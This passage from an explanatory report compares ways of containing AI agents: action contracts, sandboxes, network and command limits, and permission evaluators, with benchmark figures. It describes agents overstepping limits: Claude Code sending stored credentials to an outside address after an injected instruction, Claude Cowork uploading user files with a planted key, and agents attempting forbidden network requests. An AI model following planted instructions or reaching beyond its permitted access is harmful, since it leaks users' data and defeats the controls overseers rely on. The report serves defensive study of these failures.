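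The contracts also named all 56 objects that the system changed, so anyone checking the record could see what the planner had intended. When the planner added work that the user hadn't requested, the contracts helped by letting the trusted model carry out just the authorised part. It completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. The agent completed it in 16 of 30 with the better-informed reviewer, which could only accept or refuse a whole command.

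In the experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers then clarified which environment each request referred to. With contracts, the system changed a wrong object in 29 of the 64 runs in which it changed anything. In all 29, the contract had already named the wrong object, so the system carried out the planner's mistake. An instruction to decline when unsure made no difference, because the trusted model could not look up whose objects they were.

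### Containment

Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever the evaluator approves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, an evaluator that compared the action with the user's request would not have flagged it. Limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the leak.

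Containment can also fail if the limits are too broad. In Claude Cowork, the network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. A malicious file contained a key to an attacker's account with that service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed the upload because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now allows only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to connect to a payment service could use that connection to pay anyone. The company using the agent could cap each payment at £2,000 or permit payments only to registered suppliers.

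Telling an agent its limits is much weaker than enforcing them. Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Coding agents worked on small projects with their permission prompts switched off. Some had a one-page file of rules, and some ran behind a separate gate that blocked forbidden network requests. Agents behind the gate attempted such requests in five of 90 steps, including two with the rules file, and the gate blocked every attempt. Forbidden requests reached the test service in seven of 45 other runs that had neither the gate nor the rules.

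These numbers are small, and one agent, OpenCode with DeepSeek, made all five attempts behind the gate. Because of a scripting error, the agents with the rules file always ran behind the gate in these tests, so the study can't show how well the file would have worked alone. The rules also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because it followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks.

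Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of limit across six coding agents in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted misleading material in ordinary coding tasks, then checked for specific harmful effects and for correct completion of the legitimate work. The table shows the share of harm checks that found a harmful effect and the share of work checks that passed.

| Limit | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
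|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Allowlist of commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Denylist of commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Restricted file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |

Each limit had its own set of tasks, so the rows don't show which limit is best. The denylist result may be optimistic, because Chen and Lin found gaps in most real denylists. The same limit can also work much better in one product than in another. Restricting file paths reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code.

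The study also tested an evaluator, a separate language model that reviewed the agents' permission requests. With the evaluator, 29.2% of the checks found a harmful effect, compared with 95.6% when the harness approved everything. The agents completed 77.1% of the work with the evaluator and 95.4% without it. The rate of harmful effects with the evaluator ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex.

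### Whether binding is worth its cost

An evaluator's verdict covers only the call and the facts it examined, so it no longer applies if either changes. Whether the extra mechanisms are justified depends on how often this happens.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the classifier made about 1.7 misses and 9,950 correct approvals. If one in 5,900 of those correct approvals became harmfully out of date before the action ran, outdated approvals would do about as much damage as the misses. Nobody has measured this rate in everyday use. It is probably much lower for a coding agent that runs a local command within seconds, but it could easily be higher for payments that wait overnight for a manager.

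Checking each step just before it runs leaves little time for anything to change, which is a good argument against binding when the harness passes the approved call straight to the tool, the only likely changes are accidental, and someone can undo a mistake. The argument fails when a person takes an hour to approve, when the harness saves the call and rebuilds it later, or when an attacker can choose the moment of the change. A late check also has to look up the facts again, so it is effectively a version condition. Running the exact call that the evaluator approved adds so little overhead that there is hardly ever a reason not to do it.

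The need to replan is a stronger argument against fixing a whole plan than against binding single calls. If an agent finds the invoice missing, it can propose a new step, and the evaluator can approve it separately. This requires new approvals, but their number was modest in the tests of Progent. A fixed plan suits a routine payment or a meeting request. In debugging, the agent learns what to do from the material it reads. Losing a third of successful repairs is a serious drawback there, so a sandbox is probably a better choice.

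Critics are also right that a binding does not stop an action that was wrongly approved. When users don't state the scope of a request, evaluators approve so many unauthorised actions that clarifying the request or giving the evaluator better information will usually prevent more harm than a digest. Once a company has written down its payment rules and given the evaluator access to the supplier register, the evaluator makes fewer wrong approvals, so changes after approval account for a larger share of the remaining risk. A company that pays Harlow by bank transfer, which it may be unable to reverse, then has good reason to bind the account number and the amount, and to have the payment service confirm, as it sends the money, that the invoice is still approved and unpaid.
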